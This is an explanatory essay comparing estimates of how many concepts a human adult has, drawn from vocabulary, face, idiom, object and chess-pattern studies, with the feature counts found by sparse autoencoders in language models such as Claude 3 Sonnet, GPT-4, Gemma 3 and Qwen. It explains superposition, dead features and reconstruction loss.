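# Comparing Human Concept Inventories with Feature Counts in Large Language Models

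## What is being counted in a mind and in a model?

A concept inventory is the set of concepts a person has, such as dog, debt, yesterday and unfair. A feature count is the number of separate units of meaning that researchers have identified in a language model. Nobody has counted a person's concepts directly, so researchers usually use vocabulary as a substitute. Brysbaert, Stevens and colleagues (2016) estimated in *How Many Words Do We Know?* that an average 20-year-old native speaker of American English knows 42,000 dictionary words. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) produced a list of 33,554,432 features from a single layer of the model Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*.

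The feature count for a mid-sized chatbot from 2024 is about 800 times the number of words a student knows. It is unclear whether this ratio is a meaningful comparison, because a dictionary word and a feature are different kinds of thing, and because Anthropic's team chose how many features to list before it had found any.

### Concepts, words and facts

Here, a concept is a mental category or idea that a person can apply to new cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes concepts as "the building blocks of thoughts" and treats this description as fairly uncontroversial, but what sort of thing a concept is remains in dispute. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, gives the example of thinking that birds fly, which requires concepts of birds and of flying. The same concept of birds can be used in other thoughts, such as that birds lay eggs or that the thing in the chimney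 is a bird.

Facts connect concepts, as the fact that birds fly connects birds with flying, so there can be far more facts than concepts. A mind with only 1,000 concepts has 499,500 pairs of them, and each pair could be the subject of some fact. Someone can also learn facts about birds for years without gaining a new concept, so the number of concepts a person has doesn't measure how much they know.

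Words are a third kind of unit. The 42,000 are lemmas, the uninflected forms that a dictionary lists, so "walks" and "walked" both count as "walk". Brysbaert and colleagues show how much the count depends on such definitions with the sentence "The cat on the roof meowed helplessly: meow meeooow mee-ee-ooow", which has ten running words, nine distinct forms and six lemmas. If related lemmas are grouped into word families, "helplessly" counts under "help".

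Lemmas and concepts match only loosely. "Bat" is one spelling with two unrelated meanings, while many concepts have no word, such as the patch of carpet by a door that wears out first. Lemma counts also leave out names, so a person's idea of the Golden Gate Bridge adds nothing to the 42,000, although Templeton and colleagues' list has an entry for it. Brysbaert and colleagues count a word as known even if a person knows only that it exists.

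### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each of which does arithmetic on them. The list that the model computes at one layer for one token is an activation. The numbers that control the arithmetic are called parameters, or weights. Training adjusts them, and they stay fixed once it ends, while activations change with every token.

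Each layer also contains a block of neurons. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) use "neuron" to mean a single computing unit in the middle of that block that outputs one number. GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, has 307,200 neurons, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

An activation is also a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list, and directions in that space can carry meaning. Lee (2024) gives the standard illustration in *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*. Subtracting the numbers for France from those for Paris, then adding those for Italy, gives the numbers for Rome. Something like "capital of" behaves as a direction that one can add to a country.

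### Why researchers looked beyond neurons

Neurons are the most obvious unit to count, but their number looks like a poor measure of how many concepts a model has, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web-server requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called "polysemantic". If each neuron instead stood for a different concept, such as dogs or debt, the number of concepts could be read from the model's architecture.

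The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) set out the case for it. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the dimension if the angles only have to be close to right angles.

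When features overlap, turning one on makes its neighbours look slightly on as well, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. Interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from nearly all text. Few sentences concern both dachshunds and Byzantine tax law, for example, so the features for those two topics can share space and will rarely be on at the same time.

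Elhage and colleagues tested whether training would produce such an arrangement by building tiny networks that had to compress a set of made-up features through a narrow layer and then recover them. Each feature was zero with some fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. With five features and a layer of two dimensions, a network whose features were usually nonzero represented only the two most important. When the features were rarely nonzero, the network represented more than two, using directions that were not all perpendicular. This depended on the ReLU, a nonlinear step at the output that replaces negative numbers with zero and so removes some of the interference between features. Networks without it represented only as many features as they had dimensions.

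Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how far their result from toy models carried over to real networks. They also didn't commit to one definition of "feature", though while writing they had in mind roughly a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would devote a neuron. This is an odd basis for counting, since it defines the features of one network by what a larger, hypothetical network would do. Still, if superposition holds, the number of neurons doesn't limit the number of features, and finding the features requires searching for directions.

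### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Researchers usually search for features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a long list. This list is called the dictionary, and each entry in it is an SAE feature.

An activation x enters the encoder, which scores it against every entry in the dictionary. For entry i the score is

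fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

where eᵢ is a learned list of weights and cᵢ a learned offset. The ReLU sets negative scores to zero. What remains is the sparse code, a very long list made up almost entirely of zeros. The decoder then gives every entry a direction dᵢ, multiplies it by its score, and adds up the results together with a constant b:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F

Here x̂ is the rebuilt activation and F is the dictionary size. Training adjusts all the weights, over a very large number of activations, to make this loss small:

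loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + f_F‖d_F‖)

The squared error is smaller when the copy is closer to the original. The part after λ is the sparsity penalty, which increases with each score and so pushes most scores to zero. The researcher chooses λ, the weight on this penalty. Each score is multiplied by the length of its direction, ‖dᵢ‖, because otherwise the SAE could keep the penalty low by using tiny scores and very long directions.

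*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes three features placed 120 degrees apart in two dimensions, a case small enough to work through by hand. We will call the features dog, debt and French, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). We will also assume an SAE has learned exactly these directions, uses them in both encoder and decoder, and has offsets of zero.

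| What the text contains | Activation | Scores before ReLU (dog, debt, French) | Sparse code | Rebuilt activation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog at strength 4 | (4, 0) | 4, −2, −2 | 4, 0, 0 | (4, 0) | 0 |
| Dog at 4 and debt at 2 | (3, 1.73) | 3, 0, −3 | 3, 0, 0 | (3, 0) | 3 |
| All three at 2 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

With one feature present, recovery is perfect because the ReLU removes the negative interference. With two, debt is missing from the code and dog is too weak. With all three, the directions cancel and the activation is identical to that of a blank text, so no decoder could recover the features. The squared error in that last row is still zero, so a perfect reconstruction of the activation doesn't guarantee that the SAE has found the features that produced it.

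A fourth SAE entry pointing along (0.87, 0.5) would reproduce the dog-and-debt activation exactly at strength 3.46. Its penalty would be 3.46λ, compared with 6λ for listing dog at 4 and debt at 2 separately. If texts about vet bills were common enough, training would favour an SAE with this entry. The dictionary would then have four entries, although the model in this example has three features by construction.

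### Who decides how long the list is

A model feature is a unit that the model is thought to actually use, whether or not any SAE has found it. An SAE feature is an entry in a learned dictionary. The vet-bill entry exists only in the dictionary, and real dictionaries may contain similar entries. Shi and colleagues point out that the true features of a trained network are usually unknown, so researchers can only estimate them. A label that fits an SAE feature well is weaker evidence than it seems, because the network may not use what the label describes. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are made of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact, though finding similar features in different models inclined them to think that features reflect something real.

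The researcher chooses the length of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on a layer of 512 neurons. Templeton and colleagues trained three on the same middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 entries. These are exact powers of two, which engineers typically choose as sizes and which would be unlikely if the numbers had been discovered. For one layer of one model, the three dictionaries have about 25, 100 and 800 times as many entries as there are lemmas in the count of 42,000.

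An SAE may not use all the entries that researchers give it. Some are dead, meaning that they never activate on a large sample of text after training; the rest are live. Roughly 65% of the entries in the largest of the three dictionaries were dead, which alone reduces the 800 to under 300. The choice of dictionary size also depends on the computing budget, because in Templeton and colleagues' tests the best size for a given budget rose steadily with the budget. So the figure of 33,554,432 partly reflects Claude 3 Sonnet itself and partly reflects how much Anthropic was willing to spend on analyzing it.

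Counting neurons would avoid this problem because the architecture fixes their number, and in 2026 several researchers reconsidered neurons as the unit of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* offered the working hypothesis that superposition had been the wrong explanation for the classic jumbled neurons in image models. A month later, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to a model's output rather than what activates them, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

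That seriously challenges the original motive for SAEs, but it hasn't settled the question. Tigges and colleagues, who favour neurons, accept that some are polysemantic. The Hindustan Times reported that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts anyone can guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does. The choice of unit greatly affects the count. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons across all its layers, or about seven per lemma.

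### Units held, units active, information stored

Even once the unit is settled, there are several ways to measure how much a mind or model contains. Shi and colleagues found the word "capacity" used for seven different quantities in research on superposition alone. The most important distinctions for comparing people with models are between the number of units a system holds, the number active at one moment, and the total information stored across all its units.

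A speaker who knows 42,000 lemmas uses perhaps ten in a sentence. Claude 3 Sonnet's largest feature dictionary had over 33 million entries, but fewer than 300 were active on an average token, less than one in 100,000. The total and the number in use also need not grow in proportion. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons a model must keep for each token so that its predictions stay almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the required share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the required number rose about twentyfold.

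Stored information is measured in bits. One bit halves a set of equally likely possibilities, so picking out one of eight takes three bits. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, measure the information gained by learning as the uncertainty before it minus the uncertainty after it. They assume a lexicon of about 40,000 words and estimate that the meanings of those words take 12 million bits, or 300 per word. Their lower bound is 553,809 bits, which assumes that people are born with all the concepts and only need to learn which word goes with which concept. Both estimates cover the same number of words, but they differ by a factor of more than twenty.

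In a model, by contrast, the number of units can grow without any increase in information. What the model has learned is stored in its parameters, and training an SAE, which is a separate network, doesn't change them. Anthropic could train a dictionary with twice as many features on the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet without adding to what the model has learned.

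## How many concepts does an adult have?

People can't list all their concepts, and researchers disagree about whether minds hold definite units that could be counted, so every published figure is a count of something that stands in for concepts. Researchers have estimated how many words, phrases, kinds of object, faces and chess patterns people know.

### A vocabulary test with 221,268 participants

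Brysbaert and colleagues' figure of 42,000 lemmas is the best supported of these. They first compiled a list of 61,800 English lemmas from word-frequency lists and free spell-checker files, keeping words that a non-specialist might want to know. For example, they included "aardvark" and "zymurgy" (the chemistry of brewing) but left out "aasvogel" and "zymometer". In an online test, each participant then saw 67 random words from the list, mixed with 33 made-up words, and marked the ones they knew.

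Someone who marked everything would appear to know every word, so the test penalizes guessing. The score is the percentage of real words that a participant marks minus the percentage of made-up ones. A participant who marks 55 of the 67 real words (82.1%) and 3 of the 33 made-up ones (9.1%) scores 73.0%, which corresponds to about 45,100 of the 61,800 lemmas.

This correction is slightly too large. Suppose a participant knows 70% of the real words and marks 10% of the words they don't know, real or made-up. They will mark 73% of the real words and 10% of the made-up ones, so they will score 63% instead of 70%. The error is small for people who rarely mark a made-up word.

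Brysbaert and colleagues collected 265,346 sessions from 221,268 people. They used at most three from each person, because some people took the test more than 100 times. The median 20-year-old native speaker of American English scored 68.0%, or 42,000 lemmas. The range was from 27,100 for the lowest 5% to 51,700 for the highest 5%. The median 60-year-old knew 48,200, a gain of about one lemma every two days from age 20 to 60. More educated people also knew more words. The participants were volunteers, and people who choose to take a vocabulary test probably know more words than people who don't, so the true averages may be somewhat lower.

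In the same study, grouping the 61,800 lemmas by their base words produced 18,269 word families, and the median 20-year-old knew 60.8% of the base words, or 11,100. This percentage is lower than the one for lemmas because well-known lemmas tend to come from large families. The family of "man" has 325 members, including "repairman" and "congressman", while that of "foramen", an opening in a bone, has four.

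The other number, 4,200, is an estimate of the number of multiword expressions whose meaning isn't clear from their parts, such as "kick the bucket". Brysbaert and colleagues didn't test participants on these. They took 10% of the number of lemmas, because an earlier list included 505 such expressions among the 5,000 most frequent words of English.

### Longer lists, larger vocabularies

A participant gets no credit for a word that isn't on the list, so the length of the list limits the result. *Prevalence norms for 40,777 Catalan words* (Guasch, Boada and colleagues, 2022) used nearly the same test, with 84 real words and 36 made-up ones per session. The mean score over 204,645 sessions was 66.4%, or about 27,100 words. A German study that Brysbaert and colleagues discuss started from 117,000 lemmas and concluded that adults know 73,000, or 62%. The percentages for the three languages are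 similar, but the largest total is almost three times the smallest.

Some of this difference is real. German writes many compounds as one word where English uses two, which gives its speakers more lemmas to know. The three groups also weren't matched. The Catalan participants were 49 years old on average, and Guasch and colleagues found that age influenced vocabulary more than any other participant characteristic they examined.

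Brysbaert and colleagues are fairly confident that a longer English list would hardly change their total, since it would mostly add specialist words that few people know. That seems right for words like "zymometer", but the German study also found that adults know 33,000 words that can't be divided into smaller meaningful parts. That is three times the number of English word families, and compounds can't explain the difference. Brysbaert and colleagues suggested comparing the two lists to find out why.

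### What counts as a word, and as knowing one

Estimates for English alone vary even more. Brysbaert and colleagues collected seven earlier estimates, mostly for first-year university students, that range from 9,800 to 215,000.

The highest estimate of vocabulary size comes from a 1946 study by Hartmann, who picked 50 entries at regular intervals from a dictionary of 400,000 and asked 106 undergraduates to define them. They defined 26.9 on average, which scales to about 215,000 for the whole dictionary. That dictionary included names, inflected forms, derived words and compounds. In 1990 Goulden, Nation and Read used a later edition but counted only its 54,000 base words, and arrived at 17,200. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than twelve, mostly because the studies counted different things as words.

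Estimates also depend on what counts as knowing a word. Goulden and his co-authors asked people only whether they knew each word. In 2013, Milton and Treffers-Daller used the same words but asked for a synonym or an explanation, and the estimate fell to 9,800. The stricter test may not explain the whole drop, because their participants were mainly first-year students, while the earlier ones were graduates.

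The standard figure of 42,000 still comes from yes/no tests. Bethke, Meyer and Hintz (2025) cite it in *The German Auditory and Image (GAudI) vocabulary test*, but point out that people can tell a real word from made-up ones without knowing what it means. In their test, participants hear a word and choose the matching picture from four. This comes closer to testing a concept, but the test has only 85 items and isn't designed to estimate a total.

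If the proportional drop from 17,200 to 9,800 also applied to lemmas, a 20-year-old could explain roughly 24,000 of the 42,000. Even that isn't quite a count of concepts, because someone who can't define "halberd" may still recognize one in a museum.

### Why no word list is complete

New word forms keep turning up however much text one examines. Herdan's law, also called Heaps' law, describes how their number grows:

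V = K × N^β

Here N is the number of running words in a sample of text, V is the number of distinct forms among them, and K and β are constants that depend on the kind of text. Because β is less than 1, V grows more slowly as N increases, but it never stops growing.

Brysbaert and colleagues use a version that Gerlach and Altmann fitted to Google's collection of digitized books, counting only strings of the letters a to z. For samples above about 3.5 million words, the formula is roughly V = 1.58 × N^0.565. It predicts about 190,000 distinct forms in a billion words of text and 9.5 million, about 50 times as many, in a trillion.

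If a language had a fixed stock of words, the number of distinct words in a sample would stop growing once the sample had used them all. The linguist András Kornai looked for this levelling off in 2002 in samples of up to 50 million words and didn't find it. Google later released counts from just over a trillion words of web pages. These pages contained 13.6 million distinct forms, and the number still showed no sign of levelling off.

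Many of those 13.6 million are strings that no English speaker would accept as words, and many others are names, misspellings or foreign words. Stricter definitions of a word lower the curve, but it keeps rising. Church (2011), in *How Many Multiword Expressions do People Know?*, shows this by reproducing plots like those the linguist Mark Liberman showed at a conference in 1989, with a separate curve for each definition. Church argues that the same holds for multiword expressions.

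No person reads a trillion words, so everyone's vocabulary is finite. But in Brysbaert and colleagues' data, the number of lemmas people knew rose with age up to about 70, along a curve that closely resembled Herdan's law. The figure of 42,000 therefore applies only to 20-year-olds, and an adult's vocabulary is never complete.

### Objects

Biederman (1987) estimated how many objects people can tell apart at a glance. He proposed that people recognize objects as arrangements of 36 simple shapes, such as bricks and cylinders, and he needed the estimate to show that 36 were enough.

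Biederman started with what psychologists call basic-level categories, such as "chair" rather than "furniture" or "kitchen chair". Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, had defined these as the categories that carry the most information and differ most from one another. Biederman found an average of 1.4 such nouns per page in a 30-page sample from a dictionary, which implies about 1,600 in the whole book. He counted "penguin" and "ostrich" separately but left out "wood thrush", because people can't readily tell one from a sparrow. Linguists and psychologists he asked guessed that the total was between 300 and 1,000.

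Biederman estimated that there are fewer than 1,500 common categories and doubled this to 3,000, to allow for errors and for categories specific to one person. He then assumed that each category has ten easily distinguishable shapes on average, which gave his estimate of 30,000 objects. He thought elephants have one or only a few such shapes, and lamps perhaps 15 or more.

He called the estimate liberal, and his argument gave him good reason to choose a high number. He calculated that arrangements of three of his shapes could represent 154 million objects, so his theory would hold even if the true number were several times 30,000. The figure is much weaker as a count of concepts. The dictionary sample supports about 1,600 categories, and the remaining factor of nearly 20 comes from assumptions. A person who can tell 15 shapes of lamp apart doesn't obviously have 15 concepts of lamps. The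 method also misses concepts of things that have no shape, such as debt.

### Faces

Jenkins, Dowsett and Burton (2018), in *How many faces do people know?*, combined a memory task with a recognition task. They gave 25 students in Scotland an hour to list people they knew personally whose faces they could picture or expected to recognize, and another hour to do the same for famous people. On average, the students listed 362 people they knew personally and 290 famous people. They were still adding faces when time ran out, but more and more slowly. Jenkins and colleagues extended this trend to the point where the students would have had no faces left to add, which raised the averages to 549 and 395, or 944 in total.

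People recognize many more faces than they can recall. Jenkins and colleagues showed the students two photographs each of 3,441 public figures and counted a face as known only if the student recognized both. The students recognized 4.62 faces in this set for every one they had listed. Scaling up the students' totals in the same proportion gave an average of 4,240 faces, which the researchers rounded up to 5,000 because their method supports only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Individual results ranged from about 1,000 to 8,600.

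The largest assumption is that the ratio for famous faces also applies to friends, relatives and colleagues, whom the researchers couldn't test in the same way. Counting a face as known if the student recognized either photograph would have raised the average only to about 6,000.

This count includes concepts that have no word. The students could list someone as "school janitor" if they had never learned the person's name, and many people know fellow commuters only by sight. But recognizing a face is different from having a concept of a person. In *This condition impacts every aspect of my life*, a 2025 survey of people with lifelong face blindness, the median participant could reliably recognize seven faces out of context, though the participants presumably had concepts of many more people.

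### Idioms and other fixed phrases

Mollica and Piantadosi cite the linguist Ray Jackendoff for an estimate that an average adult understands 25,000 idioms, about six times Brysbaert and colleagues' 4,200. After looking over several estimates, they chose 40,000 as the size of a typical lexicon, counting words and idioms together.

The evidence for 25,000 is thin. In *A Syntactically Annotated Idiom Database (SAID) v.1*, Kuiper, McCann and colleagues (2003) describe Jackendoff's view that people know roughly as many phrases as single words. They also mention another linguist's estimate, which is ten times larger, and call both "guestimates". Their database, compiled from four dictionaries of English idioms, has 13,467 entries.

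Becker had also arrived at 25,000 in *The Phrasal Lexicon* (1975). He owned an English–Russian phrase dictionary with 25,000 entries and thought he recognized about half of them. He also thought that about half the phrases he came up with himself weren't in the book. The 12,500 he recognized were therefore about half of the phrases he knew, which made the total 25,000. This is a reasonable way to estimate the size of a collection from an incomplete list, but it rests on one person's impressions of one book.

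Becker's phrases also went well beyond idioms in the narrow sense, and included "for that matter", "How can I ever repay you?" and sentence patterns with slots to fill. *How many idioms are there in English?* explains that the word "idiom" is also used loosely, for anything from a colloquial expression to a phrase whose meaning isn't clear from its parts. The 4,200 covers only phrases of the second kind, so the two figures don't contradict each other. But learning a fixed phrase doesn't always add a concept. Someone who learns that "for good" means "forever" has gained another way to express a concept they already had.

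### Chess patterns

Expertise adds units that ordinary vocabulary tests don't measure. Chase and Simon (1973) studied chess masters, who can look briefly at a position from a game and then put 20 or more pieces back in the right places. With randomly placed pieces they do no better than weaker players, so their memory isn't better in general. Chase and Simon concluded that masters see a position as a few familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks.

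A chess master is usually estimated to have stored about 50,000 chunks, or familiar patterns of pieces. According to the psychologist Fernand Gobet, Herbert Simon and Kevin Gilmartin obtained this figure from computer simulations and mathematical extrapolation. They meant it only as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

The psychologist Dennis Holding objected that the number could be halved if one chunk covered both the white and black versions of a pattern, and cut further if it also covered the same pattern elsewhere on the board. For example, a castled king behind three pawns can appear on either side of the board and in either colour, so it counts as four chunks if location and colour matter and one if they don't.

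Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*, used mirror images to test whether chunks include the location of pieces. Swapping left and right preserves every attack and defence, so it shouldn't affect memory if chunks include only how pieces relate to one another. They first ran a computer model that had learned up to 70,000 patterns, with their locations, from grandmaster games. It recalled an average of 65.4% of the pieces in normal positions and 53.3% when left and right were swapped. They then gave mirrored positions to 25 human players, who also recalled them less well. Gobet and Simon concluded that chunks do include location, and that the estimate of 50,000 chunks stands.

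The experiment is better evidence about whether chunks include location than about how many chunks a player has. In the simulation, recall rose with the logarithm of the number of patterns, so a small error in measuring recall becomes a large error in the estimated number. Chunks are also a doubtful measure of concepts, because a player who has stored the castled king in four locations probably has only one concept of a castled king.

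### What the counts leave out and what they inflate

Names are probably the largest omission from the vocabulary figure. Brysbaert and colleagues guess that people know thousands or tens of thousands of them. When they tested Dutch speakers on 15,000 fiction authors, few knew more than 500.

The word count also leaves out additional senses of the same word. About 5% of words have unrelated meanings, as "sack" and "second" do, and the test doesn't measure whether someone knows more than one. Counting one extra meaning for each of these words would add about 2,100 concepts to the 42,000, and many more words have several related senses. Transparent phrases such as "salad spinner" are also missing, because they are neither lemmas on the list nor opaque expressions, though many people have the concept of a salad spinner. Only the counts of faces and chess patterns include concepts that have no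 word.

Besides words that people know only shallowly, the lemma count includes some 300 function words such as "the", which arguably don't express concepts in the way that "dog" does. It also includes both "helpless" and "helplessly", although someone who understands one has little left to learn about the other.

These counts overlap, so adding them would count some concepts twice. Most of Biederman's categories are also lemmas, and many of the faces an adult knows belong to people whose names they also know. A cautious count would start from the 11,100 word families, while a generous one would combine 42,000 lemmas, 25,000 phrases, 5,000 faces and perhaps 30,000 names, for a total of about 100,000. An adult therefore probably has between 10,000 and 100,000 concepts that have a name or a familiar face. There is no comparable estimate for concepts that have neither.

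| What stands in for concepts | Method | Number | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemmas, age 20 (Brysbaert and colleagues) | Yes/no test on samples from a list of 61,800, corrected for guessing | 42,000 | Names, extra senses, concepts without a word |
| Word families, age 20 (Brysbaert and colleagues) | Same test, counting only base words | 11,100 | Distinct concepts within a family, such as "repairman" and "congressman" |
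| Opaque multiword expressions (Brysbaert and colleagues) | 10% added to the lemma count | 4,200 | Transparent phrases such as "salad spinner" |
| Idioms (Jackendoff, cited by Mollica and Piantadosi) | Expert guess | 25,000 | Concepts expressed by single words |
| Visible objects (Biederman) | Categories estimated partly from a dictionary sample, doubled, then multiplied by ten | 30,000 | Anything without a shape |
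| Faces (Jenkins and colleagues) | Timed recall, scaled up by a recognition test | 5,000 | People known only by name or voice |
| Chess patterns, masters (Gobet and Simon) | Computer simulation and extrapolation from recall | 50,000 | Everything outside chess |

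## How many features have been found in language models?

Features can be counted more exactly than human concepts because a sparse autoencoder's dictionary has a known number of entries. It is much harder to tell how many of those entries ever activate, whether they match anything a person would recognize, and how much of the model they fail to capture.

### From 512 neurons to GPT-4

In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues published the contents of 90 dictionaries for one-layer models with 512 neurons. They trained their SAEs on 8 billion activations and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 entries. Some of its entries respond to Arabic script, to Hebrew or to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. An entry in a larger dictionary predicts the "19" in "COVID-19". These are patterns in text more than concepts, as one might expect from such a small model.

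Until May 2024, it wasn't clear that the method would work on a commercial model. Templeton and colleagues then showed that it worked on Claude 3 Sonnet. Their largest dictionary had 256 times as many entries as the largest from the one-layer work, and the entries looked much more like concepts. They included entries for Richard Feynman, Amelia Earhart, mistakes in computer code and sarcastic praise. Many entries respond to the same thing in several languages, and some respond to pictures of it, although the team trained the SAEs only on text.

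Sixteen days later, OpenAI announced a dictionary of 16 million entries for GPT-4 in *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024). Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained the dictionary on 40 billion tokens of text, using activations from a layer five-sixths of the way through the model. They also found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same accuracy with the same number of features active per token.

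The main open collections since then have smaller dictionaries but cover more layers. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), at Google, trained SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. Their collection, *Gemma Scope 2*, has dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 entries at every layer, and additional dictionaries of about a million entries at four layers of each model. Neuronpedia's online guide, also titled *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), dates the collection to December 2025.

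Two collections for Alibaba's Qwen models followed. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of seven models, with up to 131,072 entries per dictionary. A month later, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) described dictionaries of up to about 65,000 entries for three instruction-tuned Qwen3 models.

Researchers have also applied the method to much larger models. In February 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire described an SAE for one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, in *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*. The activations collected for 3 billion tokens took up about 33 terabytes after compression. Goodfire didn't say how many entries the dictionary has.

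### Dead and live features

Some entries stop activating during training. Training normally adjusts an entry based on the activations it helps rebuild, so an entry that stays at zero gets little or no adjustment and tends to remain dead.

Templeton and colleagues called an entry dead if it didn't activate in a sample of 10 million tokens. Roughly 2% of their smallest dictionary was dead by this test, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest. That leaves about 1.0 million, 2.7 million and 12 million live features. The largest dictionary has 32 times as many entries as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live features.

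The share of dead entries depends heavily on the training method. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of entries could die without preventive measures. To reduce this, they started each entry's encoder weights as a copy of its decoder direction and added a loss term that trained dead entries to reconstruct what the live ones had missed. With both changes, only 7% of the 16 million entries for GPT-4 were dead, leaving about 15 million live ones.

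OpenAI's dictionary therefore has half as many entries as Anthropic's largest but about a quarter more live features. This difference mostly reflects better training of the SAE, so it doesn't show that GPT-4 has more concepts than Claude 3 Sonnet. *Qwen-Scope* uses a similar extra term in the loss and reports negligible numbers of dead features in almost all its dictionaries.

The test for dead entries can also miss rare features. An entry for something that comes up once in 100 million tokens has only about a 10% chance of activating in a sample of 10 million, so it would usually count as dead. But some live entries are of little use. In the 4,096-entry dictionary for the one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues found 168 entries that never activated on 100 million examples. Another 292 activated on fewer than one example in a million and had other odd properties. They excluded both groups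 from their later analysis, leaving 3,636 entries.

### How much of the activation the features rebuild

The number of active entries per token for Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300, depends on how strongly the researchers penalized activity, so it isn't the number of concepts the model uses at once. Gao and colleagues instead choose a number, k, and their encoder keeps the k highest scores for each token and sets the rest to zero. *Qwen-Scope* uses the same method with k set to 50 or 100.

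The active features together rebuild only part of the activation. Templeton and colleagues report that their SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance. This compares the SAE's squared error with the error from guessing the average activation every time:

variance explained = 1 − (squared error of the SAE ÷ squared error of always guessing the average)

If an SAE explains 65% of the variance, the remaining 35% could contain features that its dictionary lacks, or it could be something that no list of features would capture.

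Another way to measure the loss is to put the rebuilt activations back into the model and see how well it still predicts text. When Gao and colleagues did this with GPT-4, the SAE preserved 98.2% of the model's performance on a commonly used scale. But the altered GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

The first figure is so high because the scale's zero point is the model's performance with the activations at that layer replaced by zeros, which is extremely poor. Suppose a model's prediction error is normally 2, but 12 with zeros and 2.18 with rebuilt activations. The SAE has then recovered 9.82 of the 10 points, or 98.2%. Yet going from 2.18 to 2 may take a lot of extra training, because further improvements take more computing power as a model gets better. The comparison by computing power is more informative, and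 it suggests that 16 million entries miss a lot of what GPT-4 uses.

### Why the dictionaries can't be added together

The 34 million entries for Claude 3 Sonnet come from one layer. Multiplying 34 million by the number of layers would count many features repeatedly, because most of these dictionaries describe the residual stream, a running total that each layer reads and adds to. What one layer writes there usually remains available to later layers, and SAEs trained on those layers can detect it again.

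When McDougall and colleagues joined single-layer dictionaries into one dictionary for several layers, some entries from different layers represented roughly the same concept. They solved this by going through the layers in order and, for each entry they chose, excluding the most similar entry in each later layer.

Other kinds of overlap are common too. *Gemma Scope 2* has SAEs for three places in each layer. Google's team made the SAEs for the chat versions of the models by further training the SAEs for the original versions. Dictionaries of different sizes for the same layer overlap because a larger one often replaces a broad entry with several narrower ones.

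For one of its models, *Qwen-Scope* has a dictionary of 131,072 entries at each of 48 layers, a total of 6.3 million. The number of distinct features must be lower, but nobody can work it out from the dictionary sizes alone. He et al. claim "millions" of features in their title, but each of their dictionaries has at most about 65,000 entries, so they can reach that total only by adding up dictionaries for different layers and positions.

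Counting the features in a single layer doesn't give a complete count either, since other layers may have features of their own. Templeton and colleagues also believe that large models spread many features over several layers, so that no one layer contains the whole feature. Some researchers therefore train crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for several layers. The largest crosscoders in *Gemma Scope 2* have about a million entries covering four layers.

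### How many entries mean something

To find out what a feature represents, a researcher can read passages that activate it and look for what they have in common. Bricken and colleagues had a team member do this for 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He scored 412 sets of passages, and a score above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The median for features was 12, so more than half of their sets met that standard. The median for neurons was 0, a score that meant he couldn't form a guess.

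Nobody can label 12 million features by hand, so language models do most of the labelling. One model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a short label. A model then uses the label to predict how the feature will activate on new text, without seeing the actual activations. The label scores higher when the predictions are more accurate.

Bricken and colleagues had Claude predict how strongly each feature or neuron would activate on new passages, and its predictions were significantly better for features. In another test, Claude used the labels to judge which tokens a feature or neuron makes more likely to come next. Its average accuracy was 74% for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

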